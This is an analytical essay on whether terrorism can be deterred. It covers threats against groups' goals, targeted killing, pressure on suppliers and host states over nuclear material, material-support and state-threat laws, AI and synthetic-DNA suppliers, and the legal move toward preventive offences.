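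There is some evidence that ordinary law enforcement deters terrorism. Sin's 2024 review of two decades of research, *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, cites a 2023 finding by Wolfowicz and colleagues that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not. Nagin found much the same for ordinary crime.

Fisher is more pessimistic. He thinks that only brutal threats, such as overthrowing governments, nuclear retaliation and killing terrorists' relatives, are strong enough to deter a terrorist network and its backers, and that the United States cares too much about its moral standing to make them believable. Davis and Jenkins insisted on discriminate force and due process, and Trager and Zagorcheva warn that threatening families or whole communities could well rally support for the terrorists. I think Fisher's objection is strongest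 for the most committed members and weaker for financiers, whom a court can fine or imprison without violating the country's values.

### Threatening the cause instead of the person

Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring people who are willing to die by threatening their political goals. They sort groups by motivation, meaning how much members value their political goals over life, liberty, property and social standing, and by whether the state could accept any of those goals.

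| | The state could accept some of the group's goals | The two sides' preferences are exactly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Less motivated | Threaten life, liberty or property | Threaten life, liberty or property |
| Highly motivated | Threaten the political goals | No threat of punishment works |

On this account, deterrence by punishment is a kind of bargain in which the state must offer a group something as well as threaten it, and the group must prefer what it gets by holding back. This is possible when the group cares most about a local conflict in which the state has little at stake. For example, the United States might stay out of a separatist war as long as the separatists refuse to help al-Qaeda.

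Suppose the separatists have a 30 per cent chance of winning autonomy if the United States stays out. Training from al-Qaeda would raise that to 35 per cent, but if the Americans found out, they would help the local government and cut the chance to 10 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance of discovery, accepting the training lowers the separatists' chance of winning to 20 per cent (0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10), so even members willing to die for autonomy should turn it down.

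The example also shows why a missing "return address" matters less than it seems. The Americans can punish the group without finding a single separatist, by sending aid to the government or restricting the group's fundraising. Trager and Zagorcheva also argue that devotion makes such threats more powerful, because people who care deeply about a goal are reluctant to risk it. That is true if al-Qaeda is offering money for personal use. If it is offering help with the cause, devotion strengthens the offer as much as the threat, so the threat works only if the state can lower the group's chances of success by more than al-Qaeda can raise them.

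### The southern Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva tested their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The group kept fighting after the government overran its main base in 2000, which they took as a sign of high motivation. It had opened a camp to foreign militants at bin Laden's request and had links with Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian network allied with al-Qaeda. But its central aims were local, and the United States had little reason to oppose them.

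After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the MILF on the United States' list of terrorist organisations, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later provided intelligence and operational support to the Philippine army against other armed groups, including Abu Sayyaf, a kidnapping group with ties to bin Laden.

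In 2002 the American and Philippine governments used force against Abu Sayyaf itself, in a six-month operation with about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers. They killed several hundred members, but most of the leaders survived, two of the three hostages died, and the group moved to another island and continued bombing.

Deterrence is often hard to study because someone who did not attack may never have wanted to. The MILF case avoids this difficulty. The group had worked with al-Qaeda before, so it presumably had some reason to do so again, and its behaviour changed soon after the threats began.

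But the case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The governments offered aid and peace talks as well as making threats, and the talks had begun before September 2001. In October 2003, almost a year after the MILF's promise, the ambassador was still telling it to cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah, so the break was at best incomplete. The group had already condemned the September 11 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for a holy war against the United States, which suggests that it gave up something of secondary importance. The comparison with Abu Sayyaf is also loose, because that group seems to have mainly wanted ransom money. Trager and Zagorcheva's own scheme implies that such people should be easier to deter by threatening their lives and property.

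The case gives good reason to think that a threat can stop a local group from sheltering more dangerous ones, but it does not test whether a threat can stop a group that has decided on mass killing.

### Denial and the loss of legitimacy

Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel made a similar case inside the American government. According to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era*, they helped develop the first government-wide strategy for deterring terrorist networks, which combined economic, diplomatic, military, political and psychological measures. In *How to Deter Terrorism*, Kroenig and Pavel (2012) later disputed the belief that terrorists are irrational and will accept any loss.

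Trager and Zagorcheva think that deterrence by denial, which for them includes refusing concessions as well as guarding targets, can work against every kind of group in their scheme. They cite the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, where the attackers chose the embassies partly because targets elsewhere were better protected. Some people see this as proof that defences merely move attacks around, but Trager and Zagorcheva reply that terrorists would be even more motivated to attack if they could easily hit the targets they valued most. Wilner is less sure how to interpret such shifts, and asks whether it should count as successful influence that plotters in 2006 turned to liquid explosives after airports tightened their checks.

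Wilner adds *deterrence by delegitimisation*, which means weakening the religious or political justification for an attack so that the group expects to lose supporters by carrying it out. Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, propose challenging the story al-Qaeda uses to recruit. Kamolnick (2012), in *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, sets out a case under Islamic law against the group's terrorism, aimed at people who accept the idea of jihad.

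There is evidence that al-Qaeda's leaders cared about public support. Brahimi (2010), in *Crushed in the Shadows*, argues that the mass killing of Muslims in al-Qaeda's name disturbed bin Laden because it alienated the public he hoped to win over. Before Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, its leader in Iraq, died in 2006, al-Qaeda told him to stop these killings. This shows that people willing to die can still care about public opinion. But al-Qaeda's leaders were objecting to the killing of Muslims, and a group can worry about its reputation among its own supporters while feeling free to kill everyone else.

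### Targeted killing in Afghanistan

The most detailed attempt to measure whether punishment deters terrorist groups concerns the killing of their leaders. Leaders often send others to die but try to stay alive themselves, so the threat of being killed may deter them. Israel published lists of wanted men in the West Bank and offered an amnesty to those who gave up their weapons and accepted surveillance. Hundreds took the offer. Unlike a threat alone, the amnesty gave them something to gain by stopping.

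*Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (Wilner, 2010) examines four Taliban commanders whom coalition and Afghan forces killed in 2007 and 2008. Wilner recorded every attack in the two or three weeks before and after each death, with longer periods for more senior men. He compared the number and type of attacks, how often they failed, and whom they targeted.

| | Before the killings | After the killings |
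|---|---|---|
| Small-arms and rocket attacks | 180 | 207 |
| Roadside and other improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
| Share of improvised bombs that failed | 19% | 34% |

Total attacks rose by about 6 per cent. Wilner still thinks the killings worked, because the Taliban turned from suicide bombings, which take skill to organise, to simpler attacks, and more of its bombs failed. The targets also changed. Before Mullah Dadullah, the most senior of the four, was killed, 11 of the 13 suicide bombers whose targets are known attacked soldiers, police or guards. Afterwards only four out of ten did, and the rest attacked officials, aid workers and other civilians. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, then barred members of the central command from working in southern Afghanistan because the risk of death was too high.

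I would not put much weight on the fall in suicide bombings. If each of the 72 bombings was equally likely to happen before or after a killing, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 29 would occur by chance about one time in eight. The higher failure rate for improvised bombs is harder to explain by chance, but Wilner had no comparison group and his periods overlap. Dadullah died four weeks before the next commander, so if the window for his death was three weeks, some attacks counted as both "after" his death and "before" the next.

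Even if the effects are real, many of them may come from incapacitation, since bomb-makers who have been killed can no longer train others. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, notes that most studies credit such killings with disrupting groups, and that researchers have often either rejected their use as a deterrent or not evaluated it. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the drawbacks of violence may never outweigh its benefits for groups that use it to attract recruits. Omar's order is the best sign of fear, but it made the leaders more careful. Sin distinguishes deterring a tactic from deterring terrorism as a strategy. Judging by Wilner's evidence, the killings changed the Taliban's tactics, partly at the expense of civilians, but not its strategy.

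### Groups that bide their time

Trager and Zagorcheva also warn that deterrence may seem to work while a group is preparing a larger attack. They call this *temporary deterrence*. It can give a state time to act against the group or make the state complacent.

Their example of a stable bargain did not last. In 1996 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. In their article they judged that the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah were at war within a year of its publication. Ten years of restraint was still a considerable achievement.

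Hamas is a more serious case. It has a territory, a constituency and political goals, so under the theory it should be deterrable. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, credited Israel with considerable though incomplete success in deterring terrorism by Fatah and Hamas. On 7 October 2023 Hamas carried out a mass attack on southern Israel. JINSA's *Israel Strategic Challenge*, by an American institute that advocates close military ties with Israel, says that the Israeli government had chosen merely to deter such threats for as long as possible. The attack shows that years of relative quiet are poor evidence of what a group will do next, though not that deterrence had never worked. JURIST's *Jihadi Terrorism Against Israel* (2025), a commentary on Israeli strategy, still treats what Israel's jihadist enemies value most as an open question,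 and a state needs the answer before it can threaten the right thing.

### Cults, networks and people acting alone

Trager and Zagorcheva consider only parts of the al-Qaeda network impossible to deter by punishment. Many of the groups that work with al-Qaeda have local aims, and a state can try to separate them from it. Since no state can pursue every group at once, Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, so that each has a reason to be less violent than the others. Excessive force can instead make a group undeterrable by leaving it nothing to lose. They suggest that Egypt's success in crushing Islamic Jihad may have led Ayman al-Zawahiri to turn to global targets and join bin Laden.

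The core of al-Qaeda is harder to bargain with. Wilner asks why its leaders would believe that the United States would stop hunting them if they stopped attacking. *Fencing in Warfare* offers an answer based on "intra-war deterrence", in which a state tries to deter a particular form of violence while fighting the group that might use it. The state could hold back some penalty and impose it only in response to a mass-casualty attack. If it is already trying to kill every leader, it may have few penalties left to hold back.

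An apocalyptic cult such as Japan's Aum Shinrikyo may have no goal that a state could accept and no need for outside approval, which would rule out most bargaining and much of the effort to delegitimise it. But the cult still has money, property and members with different levels of commitment, so the threat of arrest could deter some of the people it relies on.

Someone acting alone has none of these people around them, so the government cannot persuade a financier to withdraw or a local ally to refuse shelter. It can still threaten the attacker personally or make the attack less likely to succeed, and a person who identifies with a movement may care whether that movement would approve. These approaches deter some people, but not Ignatieff's nihilist.

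Deterrence can be much more effective against attacks that need several people than against those that need only one. Suppose an attack needs five people, and the threat of punishment stops four out of five candidates for each role. If they decide independently, the chance that all five go ahead is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If the attack needs only one person, the chance is one in five. Real groups have a higher chance than one in 3,000 because they select committed members and replace those who drop out. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if it would struggle to replace them.

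Much of the evidence that terrorists can be deterred comes from groups that needed money, shelter, recruits and public support, and each of those needs gave governments something to threaten. The claim that most groups can be deterred is therefore compatible with Bostrom's argument, which concerns a technology that would let one person do what now takes an organisation.

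## The view that threats should be aimed at suppliers, backers and host states

An attacker who fears no punishment may still depend on others who do. *Indirect deterrence* means threatening these *enablers* (the states, firms and people whose supplies, money, shelter or knowledge an attacker needs) instead of the attacker. Dealers can lose their businesses, financiers their bank accounts, and a government that shelters militants its army and capital city. If the threat works, enablers have a reason to refuse help or call the police, so a society can contain an undeterrable person without finding that person first.

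Threatening suppliers, backers and host states appeals most to writers who have given up on threatening the attackers themselves. One of them is the political scientist Patrick Morgan, who argues in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* (2011) that terrorists who want to do as much harm as possible and do not fear death are among the worst possible targets for deterrence. He also considers defences against them too porous to rely on, which leaves as targets the people who help them get materials, money or transport, intentionally or not.

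### The enabler's calculation

Suppose a dealer can make a $1 million profit by selling specialised equipment to a customer who the dealer suspects is planning a massacre. The dealer puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. If it happens, there is a 40 per cent chance that investigators trace the equipment to the dealer, and then a 90 per cent chance that a court convicts. The dealer would give up $20 million to avoid a conviction. The expected punishment is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 × $20 million, or $3.6 million, so the dealer turns the order down. If the chance of tracing the equipment were only 10 per cent, the expected punishment would be $900,000 and the dealer would take the order.

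In symbols, an enabler who cares only about gains and losses helps when

g > a × t × r × L

where g is the gain from helping, a is the chance that the attack takes place, t is the chance that someone traces the help, r is the chance that punishment follows, and L is what the enabler would lose. The attacker's fear of punishment appears nowhere in the formula.

The threat has much less effect on an enabler who does not know about the plot. If a dealer thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 that a customer is dangerous, the expected punishment is $7,200, and the dealer takes the order. Punishing carelessness can still help a little. A dealer who expects punishment even for an innocent mistake will pay $2,000 for a background check that catches 80 per cent of dangerous customers, because it reduces the expected punishment by $5,760.

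Some enablers know about the danger but can do nothing about it. A government that does not control its border provinces may want to expel an armed group but lack the soldiers to do it. Threatening it more severely doesn't lower the chance of an attack, and carrying out the threat may leave it with even fewer soldiers. Governments that do support militants can pretend to be this weak.

The approach also fails when the attacker doesn't need any particular enabler. Suppose 20 dealers sell the same equipment and the threat has a 90 per cent chance of deterring each one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will sell is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where anyone can make a bomb from common objects, there are hardly any enablers to threaten.

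This is why so much of the literature on indirect deterrence concerns nuclear terrorism. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016) argues that a terrorist group could get one only if a state sold or lost one, or failed to guard the material needed to make one.

### Deliberate transfer and carelessness

After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, President Bush said that the United States would hold it "accountable" for passing weapons or nuclear material to terrorists. In February 2008 his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the warning to any state or group that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction. Levi (2008) pointed out in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* that Hadley's wording seemed to cover states that lost control of a weapon by accident. The Obama administration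 also promised to hold enablers "fully accountable". Litwak describes this promise as deliberately ambiguous because it threatens retaliation without committing the United States to a particular response.

Punishing a deliberate transfer is the easier policy to defend. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* (MIT Technology Review, 2008), the political scientist Graham Allison compares it to the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as an attack by the Soviet Union, whoever gave the order to fire. This gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to keep the missiles out of Fidel Castro's hands.

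Levi and Litwak both think this reasoning applies to North Korea, but they disagree about the punishment. Litwak wants the United States to make clear that it might respond to a deliberate transfer by overthrowing the regime with conventional forces. Levi would threaten limited strikes on military and industrial targets. He worries that North Korea might already have passed on a second weapon by the time the first exploded, and that leaders who expected to lose power anyway would have no reason to help recover it. Litwak's threat is more frightening before a transfer, but Levi's would leave the United States something to bargain with afterwards.

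Another difficulty, according to Levi, is that the United States would almost never be certain where the material came from, and would be even less likely to learn whether North Korea's leaders had approved the transfer. He thinks a threat to retaliate only when certain would be nearly worthless. He therefore recommends threatening to retaliate against North Korea on compelling but imperfect evidence, whether or not its leaders authorised the transfer, and agreeing standards of proof with Japan and South Korea beforehand. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, using data on past terrorist attacks, are more optimistic about tracing state sponsors.

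Other writers would also threaten states for carelessness. In *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, Gallucci (2006) proposed "expanded deterrence" against states that might deliberately transfer nuclear weapons or let them leak. He thought that threats would not work on terrorists bent on catastrophe and that attacking them first was risky and often impractical. In *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2005; online 2011), Corr based a similar "negligence doctrine" on accident law, under which a court can hold gun owners liable for lending a gun to someone they know is reckless. Corr argued that a state that fails to secure its nuclear material should likewise face retaliation if terrorists use it, since the terrorists themselves may be out of reach.

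Elbridge Colby, a defence analyst, made the most sweeping proposal in a 2008 essay for the Hoover Institution. He would threaten every government, organisation or individual whose material support, cooperation, complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible. One of his precedents is an old English rule, from a time when the state could not keep order by itself, that held a whole community responsible for robberies committed within it.

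| Proposal | Who faces the threat | For what | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litwak | North Korea explicitly, careless states ambiguously | Deliberate transfer, possibly leaks | For North Korea, an end to the regime without nuclear weapons |
| Gallucci | States | Deliberate transfer or accidental leaks | Retaliation |
| Corr | States | Failing to secure nuclear material | Retaliation |
| Colby | States, organisations and individuals | Support, cooperation, complicity or gross negligence | Anything from confiscation to military action |
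| Levi | North Korea only | Any well-developed plot that uses its material | For an attack, limited non-nuclear strikes |

Colby offers his proposal partly as a check on preventive policing, whose logic he thinks can become "totalizing" if nothing balances it. He also argues that his proposal requires less intelligence. Officials must learn of an attack in time and recognise what they have learned if they are to prevent it, but to punish those responsible they can investigate for as long as they need, with the whole government paying attention.

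But Colby has trouble with people who are afraid of both sides. His example is the part of north-western Pakistan where al-Qaeda was hiding. If a villager who informs on al-Qaeda has a 20 per cent chance of being killed, and one who keeps quiet has a one in 1,000 chance of dying in American retaliation for some future attack, the villager will keep quiet. Colby recognises the problem and suggests protecting people who resist terrorists, but someone would have to control the territory first. He also insists he is not proposing collective punishment, yet his list of legitimate targets includes housing and food, which families use whether or not any of them helped al-Qaeda.

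### Would a threatened state hide a theft?

Levi thinks that threatening to punish states for carelessness would make a nuclear attack more likely. He argues that Russia and Pakistan, which worried American officials most, already had a stronger reason to guard their weapons than any threat the United States could make, because their own violent militants might set off a bomb in Moscow or Islamabad. Military retaliation against Russia was also not credible. Threats would make both countries less willing to let American experts into their nuclear sites, because what the experts learned could later help the United States trace stolen material to them.

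His main concern is that a government that discovers a theft may hide it. Its allies could help search for the material if it told them, but everyone would then know where the material had come from. Suppose a government would face 100 units of punishment for an attack if other countries could trace the material to it. Reporting the theft cuts the chance of an attack from 30 per cent to 10, but makes blame certain if one occurs, so the expected punishment is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If the government says nothing and investigators have a 25 per cent chance of tracing the material, the expected punishment is 0.3 × 0.25 × 100, or 7.5. A government that cares only about avoiding punishment will therefore keep quiet, which makes an attack three times as likely.

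If other countries promise not to punish governments that report thefts, a government loses nothing by reporting, so reporting is the better choice. Levi recommends that the United States make this promise. He wants its allies to make it too, because Russia might otherwise stay silent for fear of France. Better attribution also helps. If investigators had a 60 per cent chance of tracing the material, the government would expect to lose 18 units by staying silent, and would do better to report the theft even without the promise. This is one reason Levi treats North Korea differently. He believes the United States could probably trace North Korean material, thanks partly to earlier international inspections, so North Korea's leaders would gain less by keeping quiet.

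The calculation leaves out the government's fear that the thieves will attack its own cities. Levi relies on that fear when he argues that Russia and Pakistan need no further reason to guard their weapons. It would also encourage them to ask for help after a theft, so the danger of concealment may be smaller than he suggests. The danger would still be serious if the government thought it could recover the material alone or was too embarrassed to admit the loss.

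One reply to Levi is that states could punish the concealment of a theft instead of the theft itself. He answers that it would be extremely hard to prove that capable officials knew about a theft in advance, and that any threat would still discourage cooperation. Allison suggests judging states by degrees of blame. He proposes an alliance whose members would meet common security standards, let the others verify this, and deposit samples of their nuclear material in an international library. If terrorists stole material from a member that had complied, the others would consider that member less negligent. For a state that knowingly let terrorists get such material, he suggests that financial reparations might be a more realistic penalty than military retaliation. The alliance should reward openness before a theft, although a state with bad security would have little reason to join.

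Litwak hopes that fear of an ambiguous threat will lead careless states to improve their security, but he accepts that too much emphasis on punishment can make them less willing to cooperate. He thinks policymakers can manage this tension without resolving it. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) also recommends a broad and ambiguous policy, because the prospects for deterrence through attribution are uncertain. Levi, however, sees ambiguity as part of the problem, since a government deciding whether to report a theft may assume the worst.

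Levi would still hold states responsible for their everyday security, for instance by making military sales to Pakistan depend on it. Shavell's analysis of accidents supports this. A modest penalty for every lapse can work better than a huge one imposed only after a disaster, and a state that has already faced the penalty for poor security loses less by reporting a theft. *Mutually Assured Support*, a separate proposal, relies even less on punishment. All participating nations would promise in advance to mobilise fully to help any of them that suffered a nuclear terrorist attack.

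### Libya, the Taliban and the Khan network

Libya under Muammar Qaddafi supported terrorist groups for years. The United States, which had already imposed its own sanctions, bombed the country in April 1986. According to Collins, in *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism*, Libya then supported fewer attacks, but they killed far more people. The worst was the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, which killed 270 people. According to an analysis for the Washington Institute, the air strikes did not deter Qaddafi because their limited scale and the objections of France and Germany convinced him that the United States could not or would not seriously damage his regime.

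Collins found that Libya essentially dismantled its support for terrorism after the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992. Over the following decade, nobody linked the regime to any attack on Americans. Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing in 1999, agreed a settlement over the bombing in August 2003, and gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes that December.

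Broad international participation in the pressure on Libya seems to have made a difference, but Libya changed its behaviour in several steps, and different pressures may explain different steps. Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, judge that American pressure failed between 1981 and 1988, had mixed results from 1989 to 1998, and succeeded only afterwards, when secret talks accompanied it. They argue that coercion works best when it demands a change of policy rather than a change of regime, and when the target trusts that it will be rewarded for complying and believes that it will suffer for refusing. Domestic conditions also matter, because a regime's elites can either block outside pressure or pass it on. Litwak emphasises that Qaddafi received a tacit assurance that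 his government could survive if he changed his behaviour.

The Libyan case is good evidence that pressure can change a sponsor's behaviour, though it comes from one country with one ruler. The Soviet Union, which had armed Libya, collapsed a few months before the UN sanctions began, so the effect of the sanctions is hard to isolate. *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005) describes how Libya weakened support for the sanctions by appealing to the same principles of due process and peaceful settlement that its accusers had invoked against it. A sponsor with many allies might have outlasted the sanctions.

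Threats failed against the Taliban in Afghanistan. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 1999 to make them surrender Osama bin Laden, and they refused. They refused again after September 11, when Bush demanded that they hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate, although this threat was clear, believable and far greater than any Libya had faced. American-led forces drove the Taliban from power within three months.

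The Taliban's leaders may have doubted the earlier threats, since the United States had answered al-Qaeda's 1998 embassy bombings with only a brief missile strike. They may also have valued bin Laden's fighters and their religious reputation more than they feared losing power. Either way, threatening the host did not prevent the September 11 attacks. Carrying out the threat may have influenced other governments. Colby notes that Pakistan quickly complied with American demands after reportedly receiving a severe warning. But Allison pointed out in 2008 that bin Laden was by then plotting from Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons.

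Pakistan also shows that a state may not punish an enabler whose help it needs. The scientist A. Q. Khan, a national hero for his part in building Pakistan's bomb, ran a black market that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, and much of the evidence emerged when Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Litwak reports that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, assured Bush that Pakistani officials had not been involved. Many experts found this hard to believe, but the Bush administration wanted Pakistan's cooperation against al-Qaeda and evidently decided not to impose sanctions on Pakistan. Musharraf pardoned Khan and placed him under house arrest.

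The Khan network's buyers were governments, not terrorists, though other Pakistani nuclear scientists met bin Laden in August 2001. In the formula, t was close to one for the network after 2003, because investigators knew who had supplied the technology, but r was close to zero. This weakens any threat against a valuable ally. Washington was lenient partly because it hoped to learn what the network had sold and prevent further sales, a purpose Levi would recognise. By 2013 the State Department considered the network defunct.

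### Turning the threat into law

Bombing a country because someone inside it supplied an attacker punishes many people who had no part in it. Criminal law can threaten the supplier alone. American law makes it a crime to give terrorists material support, which covers almost any property or service. One provision applies to people who know or intend that their help will be used for a terrorist crime. Another applies to anyone who knowingly helps an organisation the government has listed as terrorist, and carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies.

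These offences remove *a* from the enabler's calculation, because prosecutors don't have to wait for an attack. If the dealer in the earlier example risked the same conviction for the sale itself, and the chance of detection stayed at 40 per cent, the expected punishment would double to $7.2 million. Preparatory offences similarly punish would-be attackers before they strike. But the law can also reach people who want no violence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld the ban as applied to activists who wanted to teach listed groups how to settle disputes peacefully.

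Civil courts have been more cautious. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack, who had sued social media companies for aiding the group. The companies knew Islamic State used their platforms, but they had treated its members like any other users. In 2025 the Court also threw out a suit in which Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. Under these decisions, suppliers of ordinary products are unlikely to be liable for aiding an attacker merely because they know some of their customers are criminals.

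Governments have tried to make such laws universal. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council passed resolution 1373, which requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the Khan network came to light. It requires states to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to secure the relevant materials.

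Morgan thinks this changes the nature of deterrence. During the Cold War, each state threatened others on its own behalf because no higher authority would protect it. Under a legal regime, states punish offenders on behalf of a community and according to its rules, and the threat supports a norm that most people already accept. He thinks such a system can isolate terrorists from those who assist them, but that states will always apply it unevenly. This unevenness matters because a determined buyer needs only one badly policed country. Allison made a similar complaint about resolution 1540, which requires "appropriate, effective" security without specific, mandatory standards.

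Britain's newest law deals with the opposite problem, a sponsor that no British court can reach. The government introduced the National Security (State Threats) Bill on 9 June 2026, after a series of antisemitic attacks. According to the Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026), foreign states had been paying criminal groups to carry out such attacks, and the bill would help deter people who might take the money. The law lets ministers designate an organisation as acting for a hostile state. Supporting or assisting a designated organisation, or taking its money, can bring up to 14 years in prison.

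On 13 July the government moved, subject to Parliament's approval, to designate Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a group linked to it that had claimed seven attacks in Britain, and a volunteer corps under Russian military intelligence. This system is separate from the one that bans terrorist organisations, according to Xinhua's *Britain moves to designate IRGC, two other groups as state threats* (2026). Prosecutors no longer have to prove a link to a foreign power in every case. The Home Office warned in *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026) that people who commit sabotage for these groups could face life imprisonment.

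When a state pays for an attack, the person who carries it out is the one most likely to respond to a threat. Someone who burns an ambulance for money wants to spend the money, and is not devoted enough to Iran to think prison worthwhile. The state can look for someone else, and it will succeed if enough people are willing to take the risk.

### Suppliers of AI models and synthetic DNA

Most of the enablers so far have been governments or people who knew whom they were helping. Companies that sell access to AI models or make DNA to order have huge numbers of customers, almost all of them harmless. Many of these companies also have a lot to lose, which makes them easy to threaten.

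In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) propose different approaches to states and terrorists. They expect states to deter one another, because a government that tried to gain dominance through AI would have to fear that rivals would sabotage its projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. For terrorists they recommend nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of their hands. Governments would track advanced AI chips, and developers would protect their models from theft and build in safeguards against helping with weapons. The three accept that some individuals cannot be deterred and want firms to make sure those individuals get no help.

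Existing laws demand less than a negligence doctrine would. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and let the state sue them if they failed. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, and it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

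Rules for companies that make synthetic DNA are weaker still. Many of these companies voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences and look into who is buying. Under a 2024 American policy, federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that do so, but other customers could still buy elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. Until every supplier has to screen, the market will resemble the 20 dealers, because a buyer refused by careful companies can try the others.

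Lawsuits may place greater demands on AI companies than legislation does. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In 2026 the family of a girl wounded in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI. The company had banned the attacker's account months before the shooting but had not told the police, and the family argued that it should have.

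If courts agree with that family, AI companies will have a strong reason to watch for violent customers and report them. They would be doing a good deal of preventive policing by examining the private conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. A company that fears being sued for missing a killer but expects little trouble over a false alarm will also tend to report too many people.

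Such a duty cannot work for models that people run on their own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can use the model without the developer knowing. The threat of liability might persuade a developer to test a model more carefully before publishing it, or not to publish it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer refuse a customer or warn the police, however much it fears punishment.

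## How criminal law moved from punishing harm to preventing it

Where no supplier can refuse an attacker or warn the police, the state itself has to stop the attacker. For a long time criminal law was badly suited to this, because courts mostly dealt with people who had already done harm. One exception in England is that it has been treason since 1351 to plot the king's death, even if the plotter never gets near him. Over the past 150 years, and much faster since 2000, Parliament has given everyone else protection closer to the king's.

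Lawyers call the result *preventive justice*, the body of law that restrains or convicts people to avert future harm. It relies heavily on the *preparatory offence*, a crime that is complete once someone prepares for an attack with the required intent, even if they never attempt it. Other measures restrict people who have committed no crime. Both let the state act earlier, with less evidence of what the person would have done.

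### One plotter and seven points of intervention

Suppose Owen, a man in an English town, spends eight months working towards a massacre. In January he becomes fascinated by earlier killings. In March he writes a plan for attacking the town's market. In May he buys a weapon and visits the market to see when it is busiest. In August he sets out to kill as many people as he can, expecting to die there. He has told nobody, and he has no political or religious cause.

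| When the state may act | Main British law | Maximum penalty | Does it cover Owen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed harm | Murder | Life | Only if he survives |
| Attempt | Criminal Attempts Act 1981 | Life | Only when he is about to attack |
| Conspiracy | Criminal Law Act 1977 | Life | No, because he has no partner |
| Preparation | Terrorism Act 2006, section 5 | Life | No, because he has no cause |
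| Possession | Terrorism Act 2000, sections 57 and 58, and laws on guns and explosives | 15 years under the Terrorism Act | Depends on what he owns |
| Association | Terrorism Act 2000, sections 11 and 12 | 14 years | No, because he supports no banned group |
| Assessed risk | Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 | Restrictions for up to five years, without a conviction | No, because he has no link to terrorism |

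The law on attempts is of limited use in preventing crime, because a person must first do something "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. In one case, a teacher found a man in a school lavatory, where he had no reason to be, and he left behind a bag containing a knife, rope and tape. In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. On that reasoning, Owen might not commit attempted murder until he was within sight of the market in August.

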